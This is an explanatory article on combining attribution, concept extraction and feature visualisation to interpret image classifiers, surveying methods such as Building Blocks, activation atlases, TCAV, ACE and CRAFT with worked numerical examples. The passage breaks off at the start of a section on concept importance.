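# Combining attribution, concept extraction and feature visualisation to explain neural networks

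## Three kinds of explanation and what it means for them to work better together

Attribution, concept extraction and feature visualisation are three families of methods for explaining what a trained neural network computes. Attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Concept extraction finds patterns that recur in the network's internal activity. Feature visualisation generates images that strongly activate a chosen part of the network. Researchers developed all three largely on image classifiers, which give a picture a score for each label on a fixed list.

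The three lines of work ran separately for years. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, criticised this separation and combined several of the methods in interactive displays. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) describe the toolbox as mature and include a fourth family, circuit-based methods, which trace how internal units feed one another. They also criticise the field for putting its effort into building and comparing methods, and very little into finding out how interpretable the models are.

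Neural networks need explaining because they are so large. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 25 million adjustable parameters, according to the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability Recent Advancements in Explaining Large Vision Models* (Fel, 2024). Each arithmetical step in such a network is simple, but nobody can follow all of them from picture to label.

### Layers and activations

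A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Each layer's activations are the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer produces one score per label.

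A convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, in the same way at every position in the picture. The layer has many filters, and the responses (activations) of one filter at all positions make up one channel. The layer's activations for one picture therefore form a block with three dimensions: height, width and channel. For example, a layer with 14 × 14 positions and 500 channels produces 98,000 activations for a single photograph.

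A slice of this block through one channel maps where in the picture one pattern occurs. A column through one position is a list of 500 numbers that describes everything the layer detects there. The list is also a point in the layer's 500-dimensional activation space, and a direction in that space is a mixture of channels in fixed proportions. Concept extraction depends on directions because a pattern the network uses may be spread over many channels rather than having its own.

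### One Labrador, three methods

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a floppy-eared dog on grass a score of 0.90 for "Labrador retriever". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* works through a similar picture with GoogLeNet, an image classifier with channels that respond to floppy ears. The numbers in this example are invented.

An attribution method takes the network, this one photograph and one label. It returns a score for every pixel, which people usually view as a heatmap. The easiest variant to understand is occlusion: cover a patch, run the network again, and record how far the label's score falls. If covering the ears brings 0.90 down to 0.40, the ears receive 0.50; if covering the grass brings it down to 0.88, the grass receives 0.02. Other variants use the gradient, the rate at which the label's score changes as each pixel changes slightly, which is much cheaper to compute.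 (RISE, a method that hides random patches, needs roughly 8,000 runs of the network for one heatmap, by Fel's count.)

Attribution over pixels shows where in an image the model found evidence for its decision, but not which visual features it used. If the heatmap highlights the ears, the decision could depend on their droop, their colour, the texture of the fur or the dark outline against the grass. As Fel points out, two decisions can rest on the same pixels but on different visual features, and the two heatmaps would look alike.

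Concept extraction starts from many pictures, such as every photograph that the network labels "Labrador retriever". It collects their activations at one layer and searches for a dictionary, which is a set of directions whose weighted sums approximately rebuild those activations. It outputs the directions and, for each picture, a number for how strongly each direction is present. One direction might be strong wherever an ear hangs down, another on short yellow fur, and a third on grass. A human observer has to supply these descriptions, because the algorithm returns only unlabelled lists of 500 numbers. The method also doesn't show how much the network relies on each direction. Grass, for example, may appear in most Labrador photographs and hardly change the score.

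An older approach avoids the naming problem by having people choose the concept first. They gather pictures of, say, striped things, fit a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for these pictures from its activations for random ones, and use the direction perpendicular to the boundary to represent the concept. This works well for concepts people already have in mind. Fel argues that concepts should be extracted automatically because networks often rely on shortcuts that surprise their developers.

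Feature visualisation needs no photograph at all. Its inputs are the network and a target $v$, which can be a neuron, a channel or a concept's direction, and its output is an artificial image. In Fel's notation the image is

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \langle f(x), v\rangle - \Omega(x),$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the activations that image $x$ produces, the angle brackets measure how strongly those activations point along $v$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on unnatural images. In practice a program starts from noise and adjusts the image step by step to raise this quantity. Without the penalty, or some substitute for it, the result tends to be high-frequency static that excites the target and means nothing to a person.

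For the floppy-ear channel, feature visualisation might produce an image full of drooping, ear-like shapes. Such an image can be more specific than a label. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it, and the label "ear" would merge them. The image shows what would excite the channel, but nothing about this particular dog. We need the activations to tell whether the channel was active on the photograph, and attribution to tell whether its activity contributed to the Labrador score.

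Attribution can also score channels or concepts inside the network instead of pixels. A simple version estimates a unit's contribution by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the label's score rises with that activation. With an activation of 3 and a rate of 0.1, the floppy-ear channel would contribute about 0.3. Concept extraction and feature visualisation don't measure this contribution, which is why the three methods fit together: concept extraction supplies a dictionary of units, attribution ranks them, and feature visualisation generates images to illustrate them.

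The three kinds of explanation differ in scope. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, such as the reasons behind one patient's X-ray result, semi-local explanations of a whole class, such as a bird species, and global explanations of the entire model. An attribution heatmap is local, a dictionary of concepts extracted from Labrador photographs is semi-local, and an image generated by feature visualisation describes a unit of the network regardless of the input. Anyone who reads the three side by side assumes that what holds for the unit in general also holds for the dog in a particular photograph.

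### Faithfulness

Any of these outputs can misdescribe the network. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network actually computes. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. If the classifier recognises Labradors by the lawn, a heatmap that highlights the grass would be accurate even though it would look like a bad explanation.

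More worryingly, a heatmap can look right without reflecting what the network has learned. Fel reproduces a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. Some attribution methods still produced tidy outlines of the object after the network had lost everything it had learned, because they were, in effect, tracing edges.

Deletion and insertion tests are meant to measure faithfulness without relying on human judgements of how the explanation looks. The deletion test ranks the pixels by their claimed importance, sets them one group after another to a baseline value such as black, and records the label's score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score drops quickly, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. The insertion test starts from the baseline image and restores the most important pixels first, so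 a larger area is better.

If the Labrador photograph is cut into four equal regions, removing the ears, muzzle, body and grass in that order might lower the score from 0.90 to 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and then 0, giving an area of 0.26 (these scores are again invented). A method that ranked the regions in reverse might lower it from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.80, 0.50 and then 0, giving an area of 0.66. A smaller area means a better ranking on the deletion test, so the first is much better.

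The baseline is a known weakness of these tests. An image of a dog with blacked-out patches resembles nothing in the training data, so part of the fall in score may come from the image being unusual. Fel adds that the choice of baseline can favour attribution methods that use the same baseline internally. One remedy is to retrain the network after each round of deletions, but this takes a lot of computing.

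Both tests work on anything researchers can rank and remove, including concepts as well as pixels. Neither test involves a human reader, and an explanation with an excellent deletion score may still leave people unable to predict what the network will do. "Works better" can therefore mean either that an explanation scores higher on an automated test or that it helps people do better at some task.

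### Complementary methods and synergy

Two methods are complementary when using both works better than using either alone. They are synergistic when the gain from using both exceeds the sum of their separate gains. Telling these apart requires a two-by-two design, which measures performance with no explanation, with method A only, with method B only, and with both.

Suppose people have to guess which of two labels a classifier will give to new pictures. The figures here are invented. With no explanation, people are right 50% of the time, which is chance. With a heatmap they reach 60%, and with a set of concept images instead, they reach 65%. If these gains of 10 and 15 percentage points simply add up, people who have both should reach 75%.

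| Correct with both | Compared with B alone (65%) | Compared with added points (75%) | Verdict in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | +20 | +10 | synergy |
| 75% | +10 | 0 | additive |
| 68% | +3 | −7 | complementary only |
| 62% | −3 | −13 | interference |

At 68%, the heatmap still helps, though most of its information was already in the concept images. At 62%, people would do better without the heatmap. In that last case, a study that compared only "both" with "nothing" would show a gain of 12 points, and the combination would look like a success.

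Whether A and B show synergy also depends on the scale. Statisticians often prefer log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, to percentage points because adding effects in log-odds cannot predict a result above 100%. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. The odds are 1 with no explanation, 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 with A, and 0.65/0.35 ≈ 1.857 with B. Since the starting odds are 1, the predicted odds for both are 1.5 × 1.857 ≈ 2.786, or 2.786/3.786 ≈ 73.6%. A result of exactly 75%, which is additive in percentage points, is therefore a slight synergy in log-odds. A result of 74% is below the sum in percentage points but above it in log-odds.

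The difference between the two scales gets large near 100% accuracy. If people score 80% unaided, 90% with A and 92% with B, adding the gains in percentage points predicts 102%, so synergy in points is impossible. Adding them in log-odds predicts 96.3%. Either scale can be appropriate. Points show how many more predictions people get right, while log-odds give more weight to the last few errors, which suits experimenters who think those are the hardest to remove. Experimenters have to choose a scale before they see the data.

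Synergy is also much harder to establish than complementarity, because its estimate combines the noise of all four groups. With 100 independent answers in each group, the 20-point lead of "both" at 85% over B alone is more than three standard errors, which is convincing. The 10 points of synergy in the same data are about one standard error, and it would take about 340 answers per group for them to reach two standard errors.

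Synergy can also be misleading when a method is useless alone by construction. An importance score of 0.31 for "concept 7" does not help a reader who has not seen what concept 7 looks like. Showing the score beside a picture of the concept will almost certainly help more than the sum of what each does alone. This meets the definition of synergy but is fairly easy to achieve, so a more useful comparison is with the best explanation that already works on its own.

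Some authors call a pair of explanations "complementary" because of how it is designed, before anyone measures a result. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) would choose the second explanation to correct what readers wrongly infer from the first. In their example, an attribution method ranks cholesterol as the largest factor in a predicted heart attack, and a patient concludes that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would alter the prediction, here lower blood pressure together with more exercise. Shown alone, this explanation could make cholesterol look unimportant.

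Xuan and colleagues want the two explanations to overlap a little, because the second adds little if they overlap too much, and the reader cannot connect them if they don't overlap at all. This is a plausible explanation of why a real pair might end up at 68% or 62% instead of 85%, but it remains a hypothesis because they leave the user studies to future work.

### The open question

Experiments with people have begun to measure "where" and "what" separately. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses one test for whether people can tell where a feature is active and another for whether they can tell what it represents. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) instead show people a feature visualisation and importance maps together and ask them to predict where the feature will respond in a new image.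 Their score therefore provides a value only for the "both" cell of the two-by-two.

Fel makes the most explicit claim for combining all three kinds of explanation. He lists "Lack of synergy across methods" among the main problems of the field and offers Lens as an answer. Lens is a public website that covers the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each class, it shows the ten most important concepts of a ResNet-50, ranked by an attribution formula. Each concept appears with a generated image and the real image crops that activate it most. Fel then writes of a "demonstrated synergy" among the methods, and in the same passage calls for a comprehensive study of how to integrate them and what the synergy yields.

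Lens demonstrates that the parts fit into one display, which is a real achievement after years of separate work. Synergy in the sense of the four cells is a stronger claim. It requires that readers of the full display perform better than readers of its best single part, and by more than the separate gains would predict. A gallery of well-matched outputs cannot establish that.

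## Showing what a layer detects together with what mattered

The effort to join these methods goes back to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, in which Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues built interactive displays for GoogLeNet. They did so because, according to Google's announcement of the same name, asking which neurons fired in a network gives answers like "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which are of little use even to experts. A year earlier the group had generated images of what GoogLeNet's neurons detect, but those images did not show how the neurons contributed to the network's decisions.

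### The semantic dictionary

The most basic display lists the neurons active at one position in a photograph, strongest first, with each neuron's feature visualisation beside its activation. The reader sees a drooping ear, a snout and a patch of fur instead of index numbers. Olah and colleagues call this pairing a semantic dictionary. Here "dictionary" means a list of entries with their meanings, not a set of concept directions used to rebuild activations.

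Generated images were chosen over the photographs that most excite a neuron, to avoid accidental correlations. If the photographs that excite an ear detector all contain grass, a reader could mistake it for a grass detector. An image optimised to excite the neuron should contain grass only if grass itself excites it.

Feature visualisation can also target all the activations at a position together, giving one image per position. These images form a grid over the photograph. The article scales each cell by the overall strength of its activations, so cells are smaller where the layer detected little. Grids from successive layers progress from edges to shapes and object parts. They show what the network detected in the dog photograph, including things that had no effect on the label.

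### Activation times gradient

To find out what mattered, the article scores every activation with the product from the Labrador example, activation times gradient. Write $a_{p,k}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, and $y$ for the class's logit, its score before the network converts scores to probabilities. The attribution is

$$A_{p,k} = a_{p,k}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{p,k}}.$$

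Summing $A_{p,k}$ over channels gives the attribution of a position, and summing it over positions gives the attribution of a channel. The formula treats the rest of the network as linear. Olah and colleagues chose it because it is simple, and expected better attribution methods to work in the same displays.

GoogLeNet's max-pooling steps fill the spatial maps with noise and checkerboard patterns. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighbouring activations, so only that activation receives any gradient. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" instead shares the gradient among the neighbours in proportion to their activations and cancels the remaining checkerboard patterns. This makes the maps easier to read, but they no longer use the network's exact gradient.

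A layer with two positions and two channels is enough to show what the two sums do. The figures are invented.

| | Floppy-ear channel | Green-texture channel | Position total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 | 1 × (−0.10) = −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Lawn | 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Channel total | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Spatial attribution gives only the right-hand column, so it hides the fact that green texture at the dog's head counted against the label. Channel attribution gives only the bottom row, so it loses the locations. Even together, the two sets of totals don't determine the table. If the head's entries were 0.10 and 0.10 and the lawn's were 0.30 and 0, every total would stay the same, but most of the "floppy-ear" channel's attribution would come from the lawn.

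The article's channel display partly makes up for this. When a reader hovers over a channel's icon, a heatmap on the photograph shows where the channel was active, but this may differ from where its activity affected the score. In ResNet-50, for example, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found that contributions occupy fewer positions than activations do (*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*).

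The spatial display computes attribution from every position to all 1,000 classes. Because a reader can't take in 1,000 numbers per position, the display compresses them into a colour, and hovering over a position lists the classes it most supports.

The same formula works between hidden layers if $y$ is an activation in a later layer instead of a class score. Clicking on the floppy-ear channel then shows the earlier channels that contributed most to it and the later channels it supports.

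### Groups small enough to read

Working with individual neurons would avoid the losses in both sums, but a layer has tens of thousands of them. Even a few hundred channels are too many to inspect, and Olah and colleagues estimate that the many channels with slight effects would take hours to examine. They therefore looked for groups of neurons that act together.

Their tool is non-negative matrix factorisation. It starts by flattening the activation block into a matrix $X$ with one row per position and one column per channel, and then searches for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is close to the original:

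$$X \approx S\,D.$$

Each column of $S$ gives the strength of one group at every position, so it forms a heatmap. The matching row of $D$ gives the proportions in which the group mixes the channels, and feature visualisation can turn that mixture into an image. For a layer with 14 × 14 positions and 500 channels, six groups would replace 98,000 activations with 6 × (196 + 500) = 4,176 numbers, which the reader would see as six images and six heatmaps.

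The ban on negative entries suits GoogLeNet, whose activations are never negative. The ban makes the reconstruction less efficient, because groups cannot cancel each other out. In the authors' experience, it also makes the groups more independent and more meaningful, though they report no measurement of this.

A group's attribution is calculated with the same formula, by multiplying the group's share of each activation by the corresponding gradient and adding up the products. The display leaves out the effect on the score of any part of the activations that the factorisation fails to reconstruct, because that part belongs to no group. Each photograph also needs its own factorisation and has its own groups, whereas later concept dictionaries use one set of directions for many images.

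The article points out that the factorisation need not aim at rebuilding activations. There are three possible targets, which answer different questions:

- **Activations** show what the network detected. A large lawn would get a group even if it hardly changed the Labrador score.
- **Gradients** show what would change the score. A cat-eye detector that is silent on this photograph could still get a group, because switching it on would lower the score sharply.
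- **Attributions** show what produced the present score. The silent detector contributes nothing, since its activation is zero, and the lawn contributes very little.

It is also possible to balance activations, gradients and attributions. The published diagram uses activations, which are the easiest case. Gradients and attributions can be negative, so they need a modified algorithm.

Melander and colleagues have since compared two of these targets. Their method, CODEC, computes each channel's contribution to the highest class score for 50,000 ImageNet validation images, keeps the positive contributions, and trains a sparse autoencoder on them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. In ResNet-50, the patterns it found in contributions correlated more strongly with single classes than those it found in activations.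 Removing the channels picked out by contribution patterns also disabled a chosen class more reliably, and fewer channels had to be removed.

The removal result is more persuasive than the correlation with classes. A contribution to the highest score already depends on which class scored highest, so some extra correlation is expected. CODEC mostly uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps from a baseline, because activation times gradient tends to be noisy when computed at a single point. On a vision transformer, contributions again worked better than activations, but removal worked less well overall than in convolutional networks.

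### The grammar of an interface

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes all these displays with one grammar. An interface consists of elements, each of which presents some content, such as activations or attributions, in a particular style, such as feature visualisation or a heatmap. The content belongs to a layer, which the designer divides into atoms (neurons, positions, channels or factorised groups). Operations filter the content or carry it to another layer.

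The article's opening figure helps a reader compare two candidate classes for one picture. A similar display in the announcement compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat" for a photograph of a puppy and a kitten.

| What the reader sees | Content | Presentation | Layer and atoms | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icons | What each channel detects | Feature visualisation | mixed4d, channels | None |
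| A selection of icons for each class | Attribution to that class | Choice of icons | mixed4d, channels | Filter by attribution |
| A map on hovering | Activations of one channel | Heatmap on the photograph | mixed4d, positions | Projection onto the input |

("mixed4d" is the name of one of GoogLeNet's middle layers.)

Suppose the floppy-ear channel has an activation of 3, with rates of 0.10 for the Labrador score and −0.05 for the tiger cat score. It contributes 0.30 to the first and −0.15 to the second, so it favours the Labrador by 0.45. A fur channel that contributes 0.30 to both classes has no effect on the comparison, although it would rank high in a display for either class alone. The filter therefore has to depend on whether the reader is asking about one class or comparing two.

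Listing the parts this way makes alternatives easy to find. A designer could replace the activations in the last row with attributions, so that the map showed where the channel's evidence came from. Olah and colleagues suggest adding training images as another kind of atom, to show which images did most to make the floppy-ear detector fire.

### The authors' doubts

The article calls its interfaces "speculative" and discusses in its closing section whether they should be trusted. One worry is that a neuron may not mean the same thing in every picture. In earlier work on GoogLeNet, the group had inspected examples across each neuron's range of activation and generated deliberately varied images for it. Many neurons seemed consistent, but others were "poly-semantic", responding to a mixture such as cats and cars. A semantic dictionary that shows such a neuron as a cat will mislead a reader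 whose photograph contains a car. The authors propose showing several images per neuron, or rotating the dictionary to directions with cleaner meanings.

Attribution has a separate problem called path-dependence. Imagine a score equal to the product of an ear activation and a muzzle activation, both 1. Switching on the ear first adds nothing, and then switching on the muzzle adds 1, so the muzzle gets all the credit. In the opposite order, the ear gets it. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives each of them 1, for a total of 2, even though the score is 1. Integrated gradients raises both activations together from zero and gives each 0.5, which adds up to the score, but only because the method follows one chosen path.

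Olah and colleagues think the problem is small between adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to linear. For layers further apart, they rely on their experience that attributions from high-level features to the output seemed much more consistent than attributions to the input. That is a reasonable basis for building a prototype, but they don't report how often the attribution changes with the path.

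They also worry about displays that are accurate in every part but still mislead people. The hover heatmap could do this if a reader takes "active here" to mean "mattered here". An experiment could test whether readers make this mistake, but the article contains none, so it leaves all four cells of the two-by-two design empty.

### From one photograph to a million

These displays each start from a single picture. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to a whole dataset in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran one million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and kept the activations at one random position in each. They used UMAP, a dimensionality-reduction algorithm, to arrange the million activation vectors on a plane with similar ones close together. They then drew a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each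 cell and generated an image for each average.

Their objective for these images differs slightly from the usual one. For activations $h$ and a target direction $v$, they maximise

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}},$$

which is the ordinary dot product multiplied by the $n$th power of the cosine of the angle between the two. This puts more weight on pointing in the right direction than on sheer strength. The authors found that it helped, without fully understanding why.

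The atlas also labels each cell with the class it most supports, calculated by applying the *Building Blocks* attribution formula to every vector in the cell and averaging the results. In early layers these labels are fairly arbitrary, because the same texture supports different classes in different surroundings. In the middle layer mixed4d, the atlas for "fireboat" highlights windows, cranes and water, although the window region supports "streetcar" even more strongly.

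Some of these maps led to testable predictions. A comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark" contained a cell that resembled both a shark's mouth and the red stitching of a baseball. When the authors pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top label became "great white shark". A wider set of such patches, each tried on 1,000 training images, switched the label to the intended class for about two in five images, or about one in two when each patch was in the best corner and at the best size. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that adding noodles to frying pans made the network classify them as woks 45% of the time, and that some other patches succeeded up to 93% of the time.

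The patches are better evidence than a gallery because people used the combined display to predict how the network would behave, and it then behaved that way. Carter and colleagues also compared each patch with random noise, to check that it didn't work merely by covering the original object. But they chose the comparisons by hand and warn that many icons yield no working patch. No one tried to design patches from top examples or attributions alone, so we can't tell from the success rates what the combination added.

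The atlas shows only what the sampled images contain, and averaging can hide rare features inside a cell. Its layout depends on the algorithm's settings, and similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers. The atlas also doesn't separate activations into parts, so a cell shows a typical mixture of features without listing them.

### What has replaced single neurons

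Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the network that both Distill articles had studied. One neuron in these layers responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which weakened as Gorton increased the pressure towards sparsity. The autoencoder's features also included curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered. Gorton illustrated the features with generated images and real examples, much as a semantic dictionary does. Gorton calls the work a very early report that rests on selected cases.

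By October 2026, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, could describe sparse autoencoders as the standard tool for extracting concepts. They also identify a weakness. The usual training objective treats every position separately, so shuffling the positions in an image would leave the objective unchanged. One object can then end up split among several features, with holes in each feature's map. (Plain matrix factorisation is just as indifferent to the order of positions.)

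Spatial-SAE adds a term that favours shared concepts at neighbouring positions, and a separate component for local detail. It recovered known concepts better than standard autoencoders in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On DINOv2, a vision transformer, its features matched concepts and image regions more closely, but it reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

Neurons can still explain a language model's behaviour with as few units as learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that could account for a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, a set as small as sparse-autoencoder features gave. Part of the gain came from better attribution. They still multiply the gradient by the activation, or by its change between two inputs,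 but they compute the gradient on a linearised version of the model and halve it wherever two quantities are multiplied. In the ear-and-muzzle example, halving would give each activation a score of 0.5.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, which learn a sparse substitute for one of a language model's layers. They found that in late layers, features that closely match a single neuron account for over half of all feature activations. Transcoders still rebuild activations better than neurons do and are much better at detecting specific word pairs, but a pruned set of neurons, after a small trained correction, stays closer to the original model's predictions.

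Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's strongest activations can be as consistent in meaning as those of a learned feature, while its weaker ones mix several meanings. If GoogLeNet's neurons behave similarly, a semantic dictionary is most reliable for neurons firing near the top of their range, and a single icon doesn't adequately describe weaker activations.

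## Extracting concepts and scoring their importance

The factorisation in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* covers one image at a time. To explain how a network recognises Labradors in general, researchers need a single dictionary of concepts that covers many images, and a score for how much each concept matters to the class. They could score concepts before they could find them automatically.

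### Concepts that people choose

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the hand-picked concept directions described earlier, which they call concept activation vectors. They also introduced a way to score them, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Let $a$ be an image's activations at the chosen layer, $h(a)$ the class's logit as a function of those activations, and $v$ a concept vector of length 1. The sensitivity of the logit to the concept is

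$$S = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{h(a+\epsilon v)-h(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a)\cdot v.$$

This is the same gradient that many heatmaps use, but taken along a concept instead of a pixel. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is positive. If moving the activations towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit on 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. Only the sign of $S$ counts, so a concept that would raise the logit slightly on every photograph scores higher (1) than one that would raise it a lot on half of them (0.5).

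Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the linear classifier, typically 500 times, each time separating the concept pictures from a different random set, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. They also sort photographs by their similarity to the vector to check what it represents. Among pictures of stripes, the three closest to a "CEO" concept showed pinstripes. TCAV is still in use, and *FastCAV* (2025) replaces its linear classifier with a more efficient calculation that gives similar explanations.

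### Concepts found by clustering

TCAV can only score concepts that somebody has thought of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) removed this restriction with ACE, introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE cuts about 50 photographs of a class into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, object parts and whole objects. It then enlarges each segment to the network's input size and records the activations it produces at one layer.

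ACE groups these activations with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. ACE then drops segments that lie far from their centre, such as a patch of grass from the only photo of a police van on a lawn. TCAV scores each remaining cluster as it would a set of segments collected by a person.

People found the clusters coherent. In a test on the image classifier Inception-V3, 30 people correctly picked the odd one out of six segments 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts. The ranking also exposed a shortcut. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected contained a jersey.

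To check the ranking, they adapted the deletion and insertion tests to concepts. On 1,000 validation images, the network kept about 80% of its original accuracy when shown only the five most important concepts. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right. They also pasted each class's top four concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, where chance is one in a thousand. The important concepts were therefore often enough for correct classification even when arranged at random, though the tests share the baseline problem of pixel deletion.

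### One equation with different constraints

K-means seems to have little in common with the factorisation of the previous section. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that both solve the same problem. Collect the activations in a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows, one per image or crop, and $p$ columns, one per unit. Then look for two smaller matrices such that

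$$A \approx U V^{\top}, \qquad (U,V)=\arg\min_{U,V}\ \lVert A-UV^{\top}\rVert_F^2 .$$

The quantity to minimise is the sum of squared differences over all entries. The $k$ columns of $V$ are the concepts $v_1,\dots,v_k$, which together form the dictionary. A row of $U$ holds the amounts $u_1,\dots,u_k$ of each concept in one image, so that $a \approx u_1v_1+\dots+u_kv_k$. The extraction methods differ in the constraints they place on $U$ and $V$.

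| Extraction method | Constraint | Effect | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of $U$ has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | One concept per image or segment | ACE |
| Principal components | $V^{\top}V=I$, so concepts are perpendicular | Amounts can be negative and are rarely 0 | A version of ICE |
| Non-negative factorisation | $U\ge 0$ and $V\ge 0$ | Concepts can only add up | ICE, CRAFT |
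| Sparse autoencoder | A trained network computes $U$ from $A$, with few non-zero amounts | A large dictionary, little of it active at once | Later work |

(ICE and CRAFT are two successors of ACE. ICE, by Zhang and colleagues, ranks its concepts with TCAV.)

As an invented example, suppose a layer has only two channels, one for ears and one for grass, and a photograph has activations (4, 2). If the two k-means centres are (5, 1) and (1, 5), k-means rebuilds the activations as (5, 1), which treats the photograph as a picture of ears and loses some of the grass activation. Non-negative factorisation with the same two concepts gives amounts of 0.75 and 0.25, which rebuild (4, 2) exactly and show that both concepts are present. Principal components might use the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), with amounts of 3 and 1. This also rebuilds (4, 2) exactly, but the direction (1, −1) means "ears minus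 grass", which is hard to recognise in a picture.

Principal component analysis provably gives the lowest reconstruction error for a given number of concepts. However, its concepts are the directions in which activations vary most, so it may miss a feature that varies little, such as a dog's head that appears in every photograph of the class. Its reconstructions can also contain negative activations, even at a layer where ReLU has removed them all.

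Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the first three methods at the penultimate layer of three image classifiers (ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2), using ten ImageNet classes and 16,000 images per class. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

| | Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | Share of amounts equal to zero (higher is sparser) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
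| Principal components | 0.54 | 0 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

To measure instability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, paired the most similar concepts across subsets, and compared the directions of each pair. Non-negative factorisation came second on all three measures in all three networks. Its reconstruction error is close to the theoretical minimum, and its concepts change far less than principal components do when the images change. They therefore chose it as the best compromise. The choice is reasonable, but it depends on how much weight each measure is given, and none of them tests whether people understand the concepts. The reconstruction errors are also large for every method, which matters for any importance score computed afterwards.

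### CRAFT and its recursive splitting

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) builds a full explanation method on non-negative factorisation. It starts from the images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. It takes random rectangular crops of these images instead of the segments used in ACE. Segments have irregular outlines, so ACE has to fill the space around them with a baseline colour, which can itself affect the activations. Training often includes crops, so they are closer to the inputs the network has learned from.

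CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all positions, so that a concept doesn't depend on where it occurs, and then factorises the averages. The published experiments use 25 concepts per class. To describe a new image, CRAFT keeps $V$ fixed and looks for the non-negative amounts of each concept that best rebuild the image's activations. It can also trace each amount back to the pixels to draw a heatmap for each concept.

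Choosing a layer is difficult for all these methods. A classifier has to bring images of one class close together by its last layers, so patterns that were separate earlier can merge. A concept for "parachute" may then mix several patterns. To separate them, CRAFT selects the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. The new concepts are parts of the old one, and a user can split them again in the same way.

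Fel, Picard and colleagues tested the splitting of concepts into sub-concepts on 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. Participants had to find the one crop out of five that came from a different concept. Experts were right 70.2% of the time with the original concepts and 74.8% with the sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.18$). The other participants improved from 61.1% to 67.0% ($p = 0.043$).

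In a separate task, people saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the sub-concept or with its parent. Both groups chose the sub-concept about three times in four. This result supports splitting concepts more than it supports going back to an earlier layer to do so. A narrower group of similar crops would probably seem a better fit however it was made, and the experiment did not include sub-groups taken from the same layer.

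### Importance as attribution on the amounts

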